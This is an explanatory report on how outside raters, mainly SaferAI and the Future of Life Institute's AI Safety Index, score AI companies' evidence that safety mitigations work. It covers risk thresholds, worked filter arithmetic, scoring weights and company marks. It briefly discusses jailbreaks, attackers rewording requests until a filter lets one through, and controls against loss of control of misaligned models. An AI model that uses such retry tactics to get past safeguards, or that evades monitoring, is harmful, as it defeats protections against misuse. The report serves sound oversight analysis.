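# How external raters of AI companies score evidence that safety mitigations work

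## What it takes to show that a safety mitigation works

Several outside groups publish scores, grades or structured verdicts on how AI companies handle severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over an AI system. These raters work mostly from what the companies publish. Part of their job is to judge whether a company has shown that its mitigations (the measures it takes to reduce risks) work.

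That judgement began to matter much more in 2025. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) writes that a company can argue an AI system is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. Until May 2025, the companies argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By the end of August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had each said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. From then on, their case for safety depended on their safeguards.

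Companies describe those safeguards in safety frameworks, which are published policies for identifying and managing severe risks from their most capable models. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these frameworks name the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it must then have. Companies revise their frameworks often, so a rater's score applies only to the version the rater read. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023.

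*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sorts mitigations into three kinds. Containment measures are security controls that protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the surrounding infrastructure from theft or unauthorised access. Deployment measures act on a model in use, and include training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring usage. Assurance processes produce positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities will not itself cause harm. One example would be reading a network's internals well enough to detect deception, but when Campos and colleagues wrote, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

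The research nonprofit SaferAI has assessed frameworks since 2024 and last updated its ratings in July 2026. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out the same month. Stein-Perlman runs the scorecard AI Lab Watch and its companion site, AI Safety Claims, and last updated both in September 2025. A Stanford centre's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures disclosure rather than safety, first came out in October 2023 and again in May 2024.

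### The if-then scheme

Campos and colleagues at SaferAI borrowed their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no regulator had set such a figure for AI, and no developer had explicitly set one for itself.

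A developer can't directly measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so it translates its risk tolerance into things it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how high a risk is, usually a model capability such as the score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well mitigations work. It could be the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, or the number of jailbroken conversations per month. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold, and if a model crosses the KRI threshold, the mitigations must reach the KCI threshold. The KCI threshold has to be strict enough to keep the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with mitigations in place, within the tolerance. A company that cannot reach the KCI threshold must pause development until it can.

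An example with a deployment measure shows the arithmetic. Every number in it is invented. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model enables a mass-casualty biological attack. Its KRI is a test of laboratory troubleshooting, with the threshold at 60%. Experts judge that a model with that score and no safeguards would bring the yearly chance of such an attack to 20%. The safeguard is a filter that blocks harmful requests. If risk falls in proportion to the share of requests blocked, then

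residual risk = 20% × (1 − share blocked)

and staying within 1% takes a filter that blocks at least 95% of harmful requests, or lets through no more than 5%. That is the KCI threshold.

Any two of tolerance, capability and control determine the third. A more capable model with an unmitigated risk of 50% would need a filter that stops 98% of requests. A company willing to tolerate a risk of 2% a year would need only a 90% filter for the original model. Campos and colleagues observe that, in practice, few mitigations exist for the gravest risks, so the strength of those mitigations is largely fixed and developers can mainly vary capability. A company that couldn't improve on a 95% filter would have to stop at the model that scores 60%.

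The calculation also needs two measurements of the model, one without its safeguards and one with them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research group FAR.AI, argues for reporting both. The first shows how much risk would arise if the safeguards failed or someone got around them, and the second shows whether the safeguards are effective.

The company's staff test its filter with 200 harmful requests, and it blocks 194, or 97%. That is above the 95% threshold, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99%. At the bottom of that range, slightly more than 6% of requests get through and the residual risk is about 1.3% a year, which is above the tolerance. If the staff had sent 1,000 requests and the filter had blocked 97% of them, the interval would have run from about 96% to 98%, entirely above the threshold. Even then, the interval would apply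 only to requests like the ones tested, and an attacker might try something the testers didn't think of.

### Five claims that sound alike

A company in this position could make any of five claims about its filter:

1. The mitigation exists. The filter is running.
2. The company tested it. Staff sent 200 harmful requests and counted the failures.
3. It met a target. The filter had to let through no more than 5%, and it let through 3%.
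4. The target is low enough. Letting through 5% keeps residual risk within the tolerance.
5. Outsiders confirmed this.

Each can be true while the next is false, and a press release can easily slide from one to another.

Evidence that a company has deployed a filter doesn't show how well the filter works. In August 2025 xAI said that it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons abuse, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that it explained neither what the filters were nor how good they were. The low rates of harmful answers that xAI reported were for its models without the filters. Stein-Perlman also could not tell whether some companies' safeguards, which looked adequate when switched on, were on all the time.

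A company's statement that it tested a safeguard does not show that the safeguard passed. If the invented filter had blocked only 160 of the 200 requests, the company could still truthfully write that it had tested its safeguards. It could also avoid failing by never naming a target, or by choosing one after seeing the result. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the frameworks of twelve companies and found no measurable target for deployment measures, such as "jailbreak success below 1%", in any of them. The frameworks therefore give outsiders no numerical pass mark for judging test results on these measures.

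A poorly chosen target is harder to spot, because the company has set a number and reached it. The weak point in the invented case is the assumption that risk falls in proportion to the share of requests blocked. Attackers can reword a request and try again. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who made fifty attempts would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after five attempts would cut that to about 14%. So the same 97% filter might be ample in one system and nearly useless in another, and the 95% target means little until the company says what other safeguards limit attackers.

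On containment, Google DeepMind said it had reached the security level that its own framework recommended for the model in question. That level is the second of five on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Stein-Perlman found the claim entirely credible but thought the level was too low, because criminals who stole the model's weights might publish them.

A mitigation is sufficient if it brings residual risk down to the level the company has said it will accept. Some writers make this part of the definition of mitigation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe mitigation as reducing risk until it becomes acceptable, so a filter that meets only a lax target would be incomplete. Sufficiency is also the claim with the weakest science behind it. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate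 that a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance, and the 20% above is an invented figure used in place of an estimate that nobody yet knows how to make well. A company can instead offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Stein-Perlman judged that the best-documented misuse safeguards of mid-2025, those of Anthropic and OpenAI, had decent evidence of robustness but not a full and valid safety case.

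Finally, even if a company is right about all of this, the public may have only its word for it. Third-party verification means that people independent of the company check that a mitigation meets its threshold. Campos and colleagues want outside auditors to check containment KCIs before anyone treats them as valid. Raters who work from public documents cannot do this checking themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The value of outside verification also depends on what was checked. If a laboratory reran the 200 requests and got 97% again, it would confirm the test result but not that 95% was the right threshold.

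### Effectiveness in the 2024 grading rubric

Before Campos and colleagues published their scheme, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had proposed a broader approach, which grades a whole framework from A to F on seven criteria. Two of them, credibility and robustness, make up effectiveness, defined as the degree to which the framework would keep risks to an acceptable level if the company adhered to it. Separate categories cover whether the company will keep its commitments (adherence) and outside scrutiny (assurance). A framework could therefore in principle earn an A for effectiveness even if nobody had audited how the company carries it out.

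Credibility is the likelihood that the framework, if followed, would achieve its purpose. Graders would look for a clear causal pathway from the company's commitments to acceptable risk, empirical evidence for that pathway, and agreement among relevant experts. In the filter example, the pathway is that blocking requests leads to fewer attacks, and the evidence is the 200-request test plus whatever supports the 20% estimate. Alaga and colleagues rank expert agreement below empirical evidence because experts may be biased. They also don't equate credibility with current best practice, and suggest that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify their safety.

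Robustness is how well a plan still works when part of it turns out to be wrong. Its four indicators are safety margins, redundancies, stress testing and regular revision. For example, a company that needs a filter to be 95% effective could leave a margin by requiring 99%, and add redundancy by monitoring accounts for misuse the filter misses. Stress testing could mean working through a list of worst cases or paying outsiders to challenge the framework's assumptions. Alaga and colleagues add that the drawbacks of these measures may outweigh the gain in safety.

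Most of this bears on sufficiency, and the rubric requires no numbers to settle it. A framework with a persuasive causal story and no KCI anywhere could do well if the graders found the story persuasive. Alaga and colleagues are open about the difficulty: the criteria are hard to measure objectively, few people have the expertise to apply them, and neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart. They also leave the criteria unweighted while granting that a framework with an F on both credibility and robustness and an A on everything else would deserve no praise. Their tentative remedy is to multiply weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a very low score in one drags down the whole. (The weights in the formula they sketch would not affect any ranking, since they multiply every framework's total by the same constant. Exponents would do what they want.)

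They suggested three ways to use the rubric: expert surveys, Delphi studies (in which experts revise their grades after discussing them), and audits. Audits suit credibility best, since auditors can see confidential evidence. The paper doesn't grade any real company, but its sample table grades five hypothetical frameworks between D and F for credibility and between C and E for robustness. Stelling and colleagues list the rubric among the proposals that nobody had applied, and object that a criterion like robustness doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. For SaferAI's assessment, they wrote 65 narrower criteria, drawn from the KRI and KCI scheme.

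## How SaferAI scores proof that mitigations work

SaferAI gives each company a percentage score for its safety framework. The method, described in a paper by Stelling and colleagues, groups 65 criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A few criteria, all in the second and third dimensions, concern whether mitigations work. The paper covers twelve companies. It omits six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but hadn't done so. Those six therefore have no score, though they might have received zero if they had been included.

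The scorers choose among seven marks. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it, 10% for barely acknowledging it, and 25% for addressing it in part with few details. A structured approach with important gaps earns 50%, and one with only minor gaps earns 75%. The top marks, 90% and 100%, are for excellent and exemplary treatment. Stelling and colleagues explain that the steps are smallest near the ends because it takes more precision to tell no mention from a passing mention than to tell one middling answer from another. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

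### What SaferAI accepts as proof

SaferAI's criteria require a company to show that each mitigation reaches its KCI threshold. For containment measures, SaferAI looks for proof that they meet the company's security thresholds, and for deployment measures, proof that they meet the thresholds for safeguards against misuse. For assurance processes, which deal with loss of control, it looks for evidence that they meet their own thresholds.

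A company could do all this with thresholds that are far too lax, so SaferAI separately scores whether the thresholds are sufficient. It checks whether the company has used risk modelling (a step-by-step analysis of how a capability could lead to harm) to show that each pair of KRI and KCI thresholds keeps risk below the company's tolerance.

Mitigations also become less effective as attackers learn, and SaferAI gives marks for monitoring them. It checks whether a company has a method for detecting when a mitigation falls below its threshold, whether outsiders vet that method, and whether outsiders repeat the stress tests. It also gives marks for third-party verification that containment and deployment measures meet their thresholds.

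SaferAI wants companies to prove in advance that their mitigations will work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their containment measures, but Stelling and colleagues gave each only 25% because none had shown beforehand that the measures suited the thresholds. For containment, a framework that includes only a process for obtaining proof can score at most 50%.

In general, they want commitments early so that staff, regulators and the public can examine a company's plans before the risk arrives. Under the if-then scheme, a company may have to pause, so it also needs some idea, before training the next model, of whether its planned mitigations will be good enough. If it waits until the model is finished, it will have a product ready to sell, and so a reason to judge its own safeguards leniently.

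Much of the relevant evidence doesn't exist in advance, because how often a filter fails depends on the model it is used with and the attackers it faces. A company can test the filter on an earlier model, or prove mathematically that a piece of security software does what its designers specified, but neither shows how the whole system will perform a year later. Full marks on these criteria may therefore be out of reach for deployment measures, at least for now. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark, drawn from industries with decades of practice, and say that low scores may be natural in so young a field.

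The invented company whose filter must stop 95% of harmful requests would earn little or nothing for proof if its framework promised only that a filter would be in place. A promise to stress-test the filter would probably earn 25%, the score Anthropic and Meta received for similar promises. If the company then sent the filter 1,000 harmful requests, found that it blocked 97% of them, and published the result in its report on the model, its SaferAI score would not change, because the scorers read only frameworks. To do well, the company would have to include in its framework both the 95% target and evidence that this kind of filter can reach it.

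### How the marks add up

For containment and deployment measures, SaferAI combines a mark for how precisely the company defines its measures with a mark for proof:

score = 0.6 × definition + 0.4 × proof

Amazon has the best containment score of the twelve companies. Its framework describes its security infrastructure over nearly three pages, including its encryption standards. It scored 90% for definition and 50% for proof, which gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. Anthropic's deployment measures scored 50% for definition and 25% for proof, which gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40%. Because definition has the larger weight, a company can score fairly well by describing its measures, even if it proves little about them. Microsoft, for example, scored 49% on containment with 75% for definition and 10% for proof.

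Multiplying the weights down from the top gives each criterion's share of a company's overall score.

| What SaferAI scores | Calculation | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for containment measures | 25% × 50% × 35% × 40% | 1.75% |
| Proof for deployment measures | 25% × 50% × 35% × 40% | 1.75% |
| Evidence for assurance processes | 25% × 50% × 30% × 40% | 1.5% |
| Justification of threshold pairs | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% |
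| Monitoring of KCIs | 25% × 50% × 40% | 5% |

Proof that containment measures, deployment measures and assurance processes work makes up 5% of the total score, and all five rows make up 13.25%. Anthropic has the highest overall score, at 34%. Exemplary proof of all three kinds would have raised its score to about 38%. A board committee that oversees risk decisions is worth 2.5% of the total, more than proof that deployment measures work.

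These weights could be defended on the grounds that SaferAI is grading risk management as a whole, and a company with good governance may be more likely to notice that a safeguard is failing. If hardly any company can supply proof yet, weighting it heavily would also push every score towards zero and hide the differences between companies. Stelling and colleagues say only that they set the weights by their own view of each criterion's importance. The overall score is a poor measure of how well a company's safeguards work, because the difference between conclusive proof and none changes it by only a few points.

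SaferAI gives third-party verification no fixed weight. If a company's mark for verification is higher than its weighted average for definition and proof, SaferAI uses that mark instead of the average, and otherwise ignores it. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, scored 25% for defining its deployment measures and 0% for proof, a weighted average of 15%. If it had also committed to third-party verification good enough for a mark of 75%, its deployment score would have risen to 75% and its overall score by about 2.6 points. Stelling and colleagues reason that an auditor who checks what a company does can hold it accountable even if it has promised little in public.

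The rule did not change the score of any of the twelve companies. OpenAI got 25% for outside verification of its deployment measures, but its average for definition and proof was already 40%. The other company with 25%, the Emirati technology firm G42, had an average of 30%. Both frameworks left outside checks to the company's discretion. Under the rule, modest outside checking adds nothing to modest internal evidence, although the two together are surely better than either alone. Adding some credit for the lower mark would fix this.

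The appendix's arithmetic for assurance processes is slightly off. The printed weights are 40% for credible plans to develop such processes, 40% for evidence that they work, and 20% for stating the assumptions behind them. OpenAI's scores of 25%, 50% and 10% should then give 32%, but the table shows 30%. Anthropic's 25%, 10% and 10% should give 16%, not 14%, and Google DeepMind should have 24%, not 22%. Most of the printed subtotals come out right if the plans count for about a third instead of 40%, but then the weights no longer add up to 100%. The discrepancy may be left over from an earlier weighting. A two-point error here changes the overall score by less than a tenth of a point, because assurance processes make up 3.75% of the total.

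A larger slip affects what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion. They give it as 54% in the abstract and conclusion but 51% in the results. The difference comes from the risk analysis dimension, where the results section gives a ceiling of 28%, which is OpenAI's score and the best of any single company. Taking the best mark on each criterion gives 39%, as in the appendix, and an overall ceiling of 54%. The correction affects their inference from the low ceiling that good methods for setting thresholds may not exist yet. With a ceiling of 39% and a median of 17%, companies have more to copy from each other than they suggest, although this dimension still has the lowest ceiling.

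### What the twelve companies scored

The table gives the marks from the paper's appendix, in per cent.

| Company | Containment proof | Deployment proof | Assurance evidence | Threshold pairs | KCI monitoring | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 43 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| G42 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 21 | 24 |
| Meta | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 21 |
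| Google DeepMind | 25 | 25 | 10 | 50 | 23 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| Amazon | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| xAI | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 0 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Magic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Naver (South Korea) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cohere (Canada) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 8 |

No company scored above 25% for proof that its deployment measures work. Six scored 25%, for different reasons. Amazon and Microsoft commit to re-evaluating their models with safeguards switched on. Google DeepMind describes an internal process for assessing its mitigations' effectiveness. OpenAI lists ways it might assess its safeguards but doesn't commit to any of them. Anthropic and Meta commit to stress-testing, though Meta does so only for models it isn't considering for external release, which is odd if the concern is misuse by the public.

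Amazon scored highest on containment proof, at 50%. It verifies some of its security measures with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, and it has a structured internal process for deciding whether those measures are sufficient. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies specify containment more precisely than deployment partly because security engineers can borrow from established practice. There is no equivalent tradition for stopping people from misusing a language model.

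On the justification of threshold pairs, Google DeepMind did best, with 50%. It ties its security levels to an account of what could happen if someone stole a model, for instance that a thief might use it to build still more powerful ones. That reasoning supports the containment thresholds and says little about how good a misuse filter has to be. The appendix gives five companies 25% and six companies 10% or less. (In the text, Stelling and colleagues count nine at 10% or less, which doesn't match their table.)

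Anthropic's 10% on this criterion is low for the company with the highest overall score. Its framework, like OpenAI's, had a clause on marginal risk, which allowed the company to judge its safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, its own contribution to the total risk would be small, and it might then lower its requirements. Under such a clause, the invented company could loosen its 95% filter because someone else had released a similar model with no filter. The residual risk from its own model would rise, but the company could still call its safeguards adequate. Some researchers fear that these clauses let standards fall across the whole industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued on the other side that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage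 if its competitors keep weaker safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on monitoring, with 43% each. For models under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, Anthropic says it must specify in advance what empirical evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and then review performance regularly. OpenAI earned its score partly for regular outside audits, but those audits cover containment, not safeguards against misuse. Outside replication of stress tests was nearly absent across the industry, with nine of the twelve companies scoring 10% or less.

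Ranking the companies on these five columns alone, with SaferAI's own weights, gives a different order from the overall scores. OpenAI comes first with about 34% of the available marks, Google DeepMind second with 29%, and Anthropic third with 26%. Anthropic leads the overall ranking, and most of its 14-point lead over Google DeepMind comes from risk governance, which includes things like whistleblower protections and a dedicated risk officer. Anthropic scores 49% in that category and Google DeepMind 11%.

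### Partial credit where nobody has given proof

Stelling and colleagues conclude that no company has proved that its containment or deployment measures are sufficient to meet their thresholds. Yet eight of the twelve companies scored above zero for containment proof, and nine scored above zero for deployment proof.

The marks and the conclusion are compatible under SaferAI's definition of the scale. A mark of 25% means that a company has begun to address the matter with limited information, not that it has proved a quarter of what it needs to prove or that its safeguards stop a quarter of attacks. A company can earn 25% by promising to run a test, before anyone knows whether the safeguard will pass.

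Amazon's 50% is the easiest score to defend, because half marks seem fair for strong evidence about part of a system. A formal proof about a security measure is stronger evidence than most companies can offer for anything. But Amazon has verified only some of its measures this way, and a proof that software enforces its access rules doesn't cover a bribed employee who is entitled to access.

OpenAI's 50% for assurance evidence is harder to justify. OpenAI earned it by listing goals for its safeguards against a misaligned model, such as the model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Stating a goal doesn't bring a company any closer to having evidence that it has met the goal. Stelling and colleagues describe the items as behavioural goals more than measurable thresholds. They had also already given OpenAI 50% for the same list under the criterion on defining thresholds for assurance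 processes, where it fits much better. The autonomy example is also strange because a model that can't carry out tasks autonomously lacks a dangerous capability, and an assurance process is supposed to provide evidence that a model with such a capability is safe.

Striking out the disputed 50% would lower OpenAI's overall score by only 0.75 points. Its score on the five columns about effectiveness would fall from 34% to 29%, level with Google DeepMind's.

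A company can't prove that a safeguard meets a threshold it hasn't defined, and most companies have no adequate deployment threshold. Meta scored 10% for describing its deployment thresholds in words and 0% for giving them in numbers. Its framework refers to reducing risk to "moderate levels" without defining moderate, yet it received 25% for proof that its measures meet those thresholds. Microsoft has the same three marks. OpenAI declined to state what level of containment would be sufficient and scored 10% and 0% for its containment thresholds, but also received 25% for proof of meeting them. In these cases the proof marks reward an intention to test safeguards, which has some value, but the tests can't show whether the safeguards are sufficient without a defined threshold. A stricter scheme would cap the proof mark at the mark for the threshold. That would lower Meta and Microsoft to 10%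 for deployment proof, and OpenAI to 10% for containment proof.

### From all public documents to frameworks alone

SaferAI used a different method for its first ratings, in October 2024. Its researchers read everything the companies had made public, including research papers and system cards (documents about individual models), and graded the companies on a scale up to 5. The assessment also covered red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of that system, defines strong risk management as a grade above 4 and reports that every company was still far from it. Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, named OpenAI, Meta and xAI among those with inadequate practices. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that the ratings were meant to fill a gap while governments weren't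 making their own assessments.

By the next release, in July 2025, SaferAI was scoring only the frameworks and using its present percentage scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). No company was rated above "weak". Anthropic scored highest with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%.

Stelling and colleagues made the change partly because a framework is a formal commitment to manage risk from now on, while a paper or system card may record something a company did once. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper. If the company's current framework doesn't mention the practice, a scorer can't tell whether it continues or was an experiment that ended. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, so a rater who reads everything may favour the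 large ones. System cards vary in depth even within one company, which makes them hard to score consistently. Stelling and colleagues say they chose rigour over scope.

These are good reasons to score only companies' frameworks when rating their commitments. But a rating of whether mitigations work then misses most test results, because they mostly appear in documents about particular models. This omission mattered more after May 2025, when companies began to rest their case for safety on their safeguards. SaferAI's next release, two months later, gave no credit for what companies published about those safeguards outside their frameworks.

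The change also makes the first two editions hard to compare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. Campos said Google did some good safety research but scored comparatively low because its policies contained few solid commitments. The research itself could have counted under the 2024 rules, so some of the drop may come from the new rules rather than from anything the two companies did.

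### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. Of the limits they acknowledge in their method, this is the most important for judging mitigations. A company could earn marks for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It could also promise outside audits and then hire auditors with too little expertise or independence. They write that assessing quality would require internal documents and data on whether mitigations perform as intended.

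That admission is hard to reconcile with criteria that have "proof" in their names. If SaferAI scores only presence, a mark for proof means that a framework contains something offered as proof, or a plan to produce some. The scale's descriptions add to the confusion. At 90%, for example, implementation is supposed to appear "complete, robust, and mature", but someone reading a framework can't see how the company has implemented its promises.

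The scores could also misrepresent a company's real conduct. A company with strong internal practices but a terse framework will score too low, and one that doesn't follow its detailed framework will score too high. As an example of the second problem, Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They also note that a public rating could encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation.

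The law may discourage the firm commitments that SaferAI rewards. Under California's SB 53, a company is liable for breaking the commitments in its own published framework, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise writing "may" wherever possible, but SaferAI takes off marks for "may". Stelling and colleagues grant that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and they regard that exposure as part of what frameworks are for. Whether one agrees depends on what one thinks a framework should do. Vague language about unsolved problems may be honest if the framework is a place for a company to work out its approach in public, but language that no conduct could contradict is of little use to outsiders who want to hold the company to account.

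The scoring also relies on judgement at every step. One researcher scored the criteria on risk identification, analysis and treatment, and a second scored governance. Two others reviewed the results for consistency, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This is a sensible way to arrive at one set of marks, but it doesn't measure how closely two people would have agreed if they had scored the frameworks separately. The marks are far apart in the middle of the scale, where a scorer has to choose between 25% and 50%. That choice on any one criterion changes the total very little, but Anthropic and OpenAI are only one point apart. Stelling and colleagues published more than 100,000 words of reasoning, with the passages they relied on and suggestions for improvement. This makes their ratings easier to check than most ratings of AI companies, because a company or a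 critic can contest any individual mark.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it rates, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Even without favouritism, SaferAI's involvement could have raised G42's score, because people who help write a framework tend to include what they consider important, and SaferAI's criteria reward the same things. G42 scored 90% each for its qualitative containment thresholds, its management risk committee and its commitment to annual outside audits. However, it scored 10%, 0% and 0% on the three kinds of proof, so the connection brought it no visible advantage there.

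### Revised frameworks and Anthropic's version 3

Two companies changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were at work, and both weakened their commitments to checking mitigations. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August 2025 version has no such commitment, only a statement that xAI may give qualified red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI's mark for third-party verification of deployment measures fell to 0%. This loss could have mattered more for xAI than for most companies, because xAI averages only 19% for defining its deployment measures and proving that they work, and a third-party verification mark of 25% or more would have replaced that average.

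In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases through red teaming and revisions to its threat models, and it listed the information it would use after release, including incidents of misuse and the results of continued testing. Version 3.0 omits the list and says that safety cases may be updated if monitoring shows a need. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for monitoring whether mitigations stay effective. They still give the score as 75% in one place, but the appendix gives 50%, which is presumably the revised score. Neither company publicly explained its changes, so an outsider can't tell whether either one had learned that its old commitments were misguided or just wanted more discretion.

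The changes at Anthropic were larger. The scores above are for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic also published the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored the policy because it was more comprehensive. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy originally set out the mitigations required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic credit for explaining this change at length in public, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, but their scores don't take the change into account. Anthropic has since revised the policy further, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026.

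SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, when version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy was in force. The paper's weights allow a rough estimate of how the new policy could affect Anthropic's score, though the calculation here is not SaferAI's. A policy of halting development when mitigations fall short counts for 3.25% of the overall score, and Anthropic scored 50% on that criterion under version 2.2. If that fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic's overall score would drop by about 1.6 points, from 34% to roughly 33%, and OpenAI would pass it by a fraction of a point.

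Other parts of the new policy could raise the score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review that covers how reviewers are selected, when they work, what access they get, and what their reviews contain. Under version 2.2, Anthropic scored 10% for outside verification of deployment measures, which didn't affect its total because its average for definition and proof was higher, at 40%. If the new arrangements covered deployment measures and were firm enough to score 75%, that mark would replace the average and add about 1.5 points. Anthropic's score would then stay almost the same even if it gave up its promise to pause.

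## How the Future of Life Institute's panel grades mitigations

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts give AI companies letter grades for its AI Safety Index. The panel considers the same frameworks as SaferAI, along with test results, news reports and companies' answers to a survey. SaferAI reads only the frameworks, so a safeguard that fails in use can't lower a company's SaferAI score.

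### From evidence to a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains and wrote a grading sheet for each domain, describing what each company has done under each indicator. They also sent out a 35-question survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu) answered it. xAI didn't, for the first time since the index began.

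Seven reviewers then graded the companies. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Sharon Li, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Reviewers graded only the domains that suited their expertise, and could give each indicator within a domain any weight. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. An A counts as 4.0, a B as 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, and a plus or minus shifts the value by about 0.3.

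Anthropic, which came first, received a C+ for Risk Assessment, a B- for Current Harms, a B- for Safety Frameworks, a D+ for Existential Safety, a B for Governance and Accountability, and a B+ for Information Sharing. In numbers, that gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The difference probably comes from rounding, because the institute appears to round scores down to the next letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, counts as a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). If the institute rounds domain scores the same way, the letters understate them, which would explain why all nine companies have overall scores above the average of their letters.

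This makes small changes in the letter grades unreliable. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in Winter 2025 to a C in Summer 2026, but its score only fell from 2.31 to 2.28. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and the institute's scorecard both list the C, but the results chapter of the institute's report lists a C+.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so a one-grade difference in a domain changes that score by about 0.17. If Anthropic had published conclusive proof that its safeguards work, and every reviewer had raised its Safety Frameworks grade from B- to A- in response, its overall score would have risen from 2.66 to 2.83, which is a B-.

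### Where mitigations appear in the index

Evidence on whether a company's mitigations work is spread over three domains, and none of the 37 indicators addresses that question directly. The last column of the table illustrates how much each part would count if reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, which they don't have to do.

| Indicator | Domain | What it covers | Share of overall score |
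|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Treatment | Safety Frameworks | Mitigations and monitoring described in frameworks | 4.2% |
| Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | Existential Safety | Controls on models that staff use inside the company | 4.2% |
| Four safety benchmarks | Current Harms | How models respond to standard tests | 7.4% |
| Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning | Current Harms | Whether users can train the safeguards away | 1.9% |
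| Major Safety Incidents and Response | Current Harms | Reported harms and what the company did about them | 1.9% |

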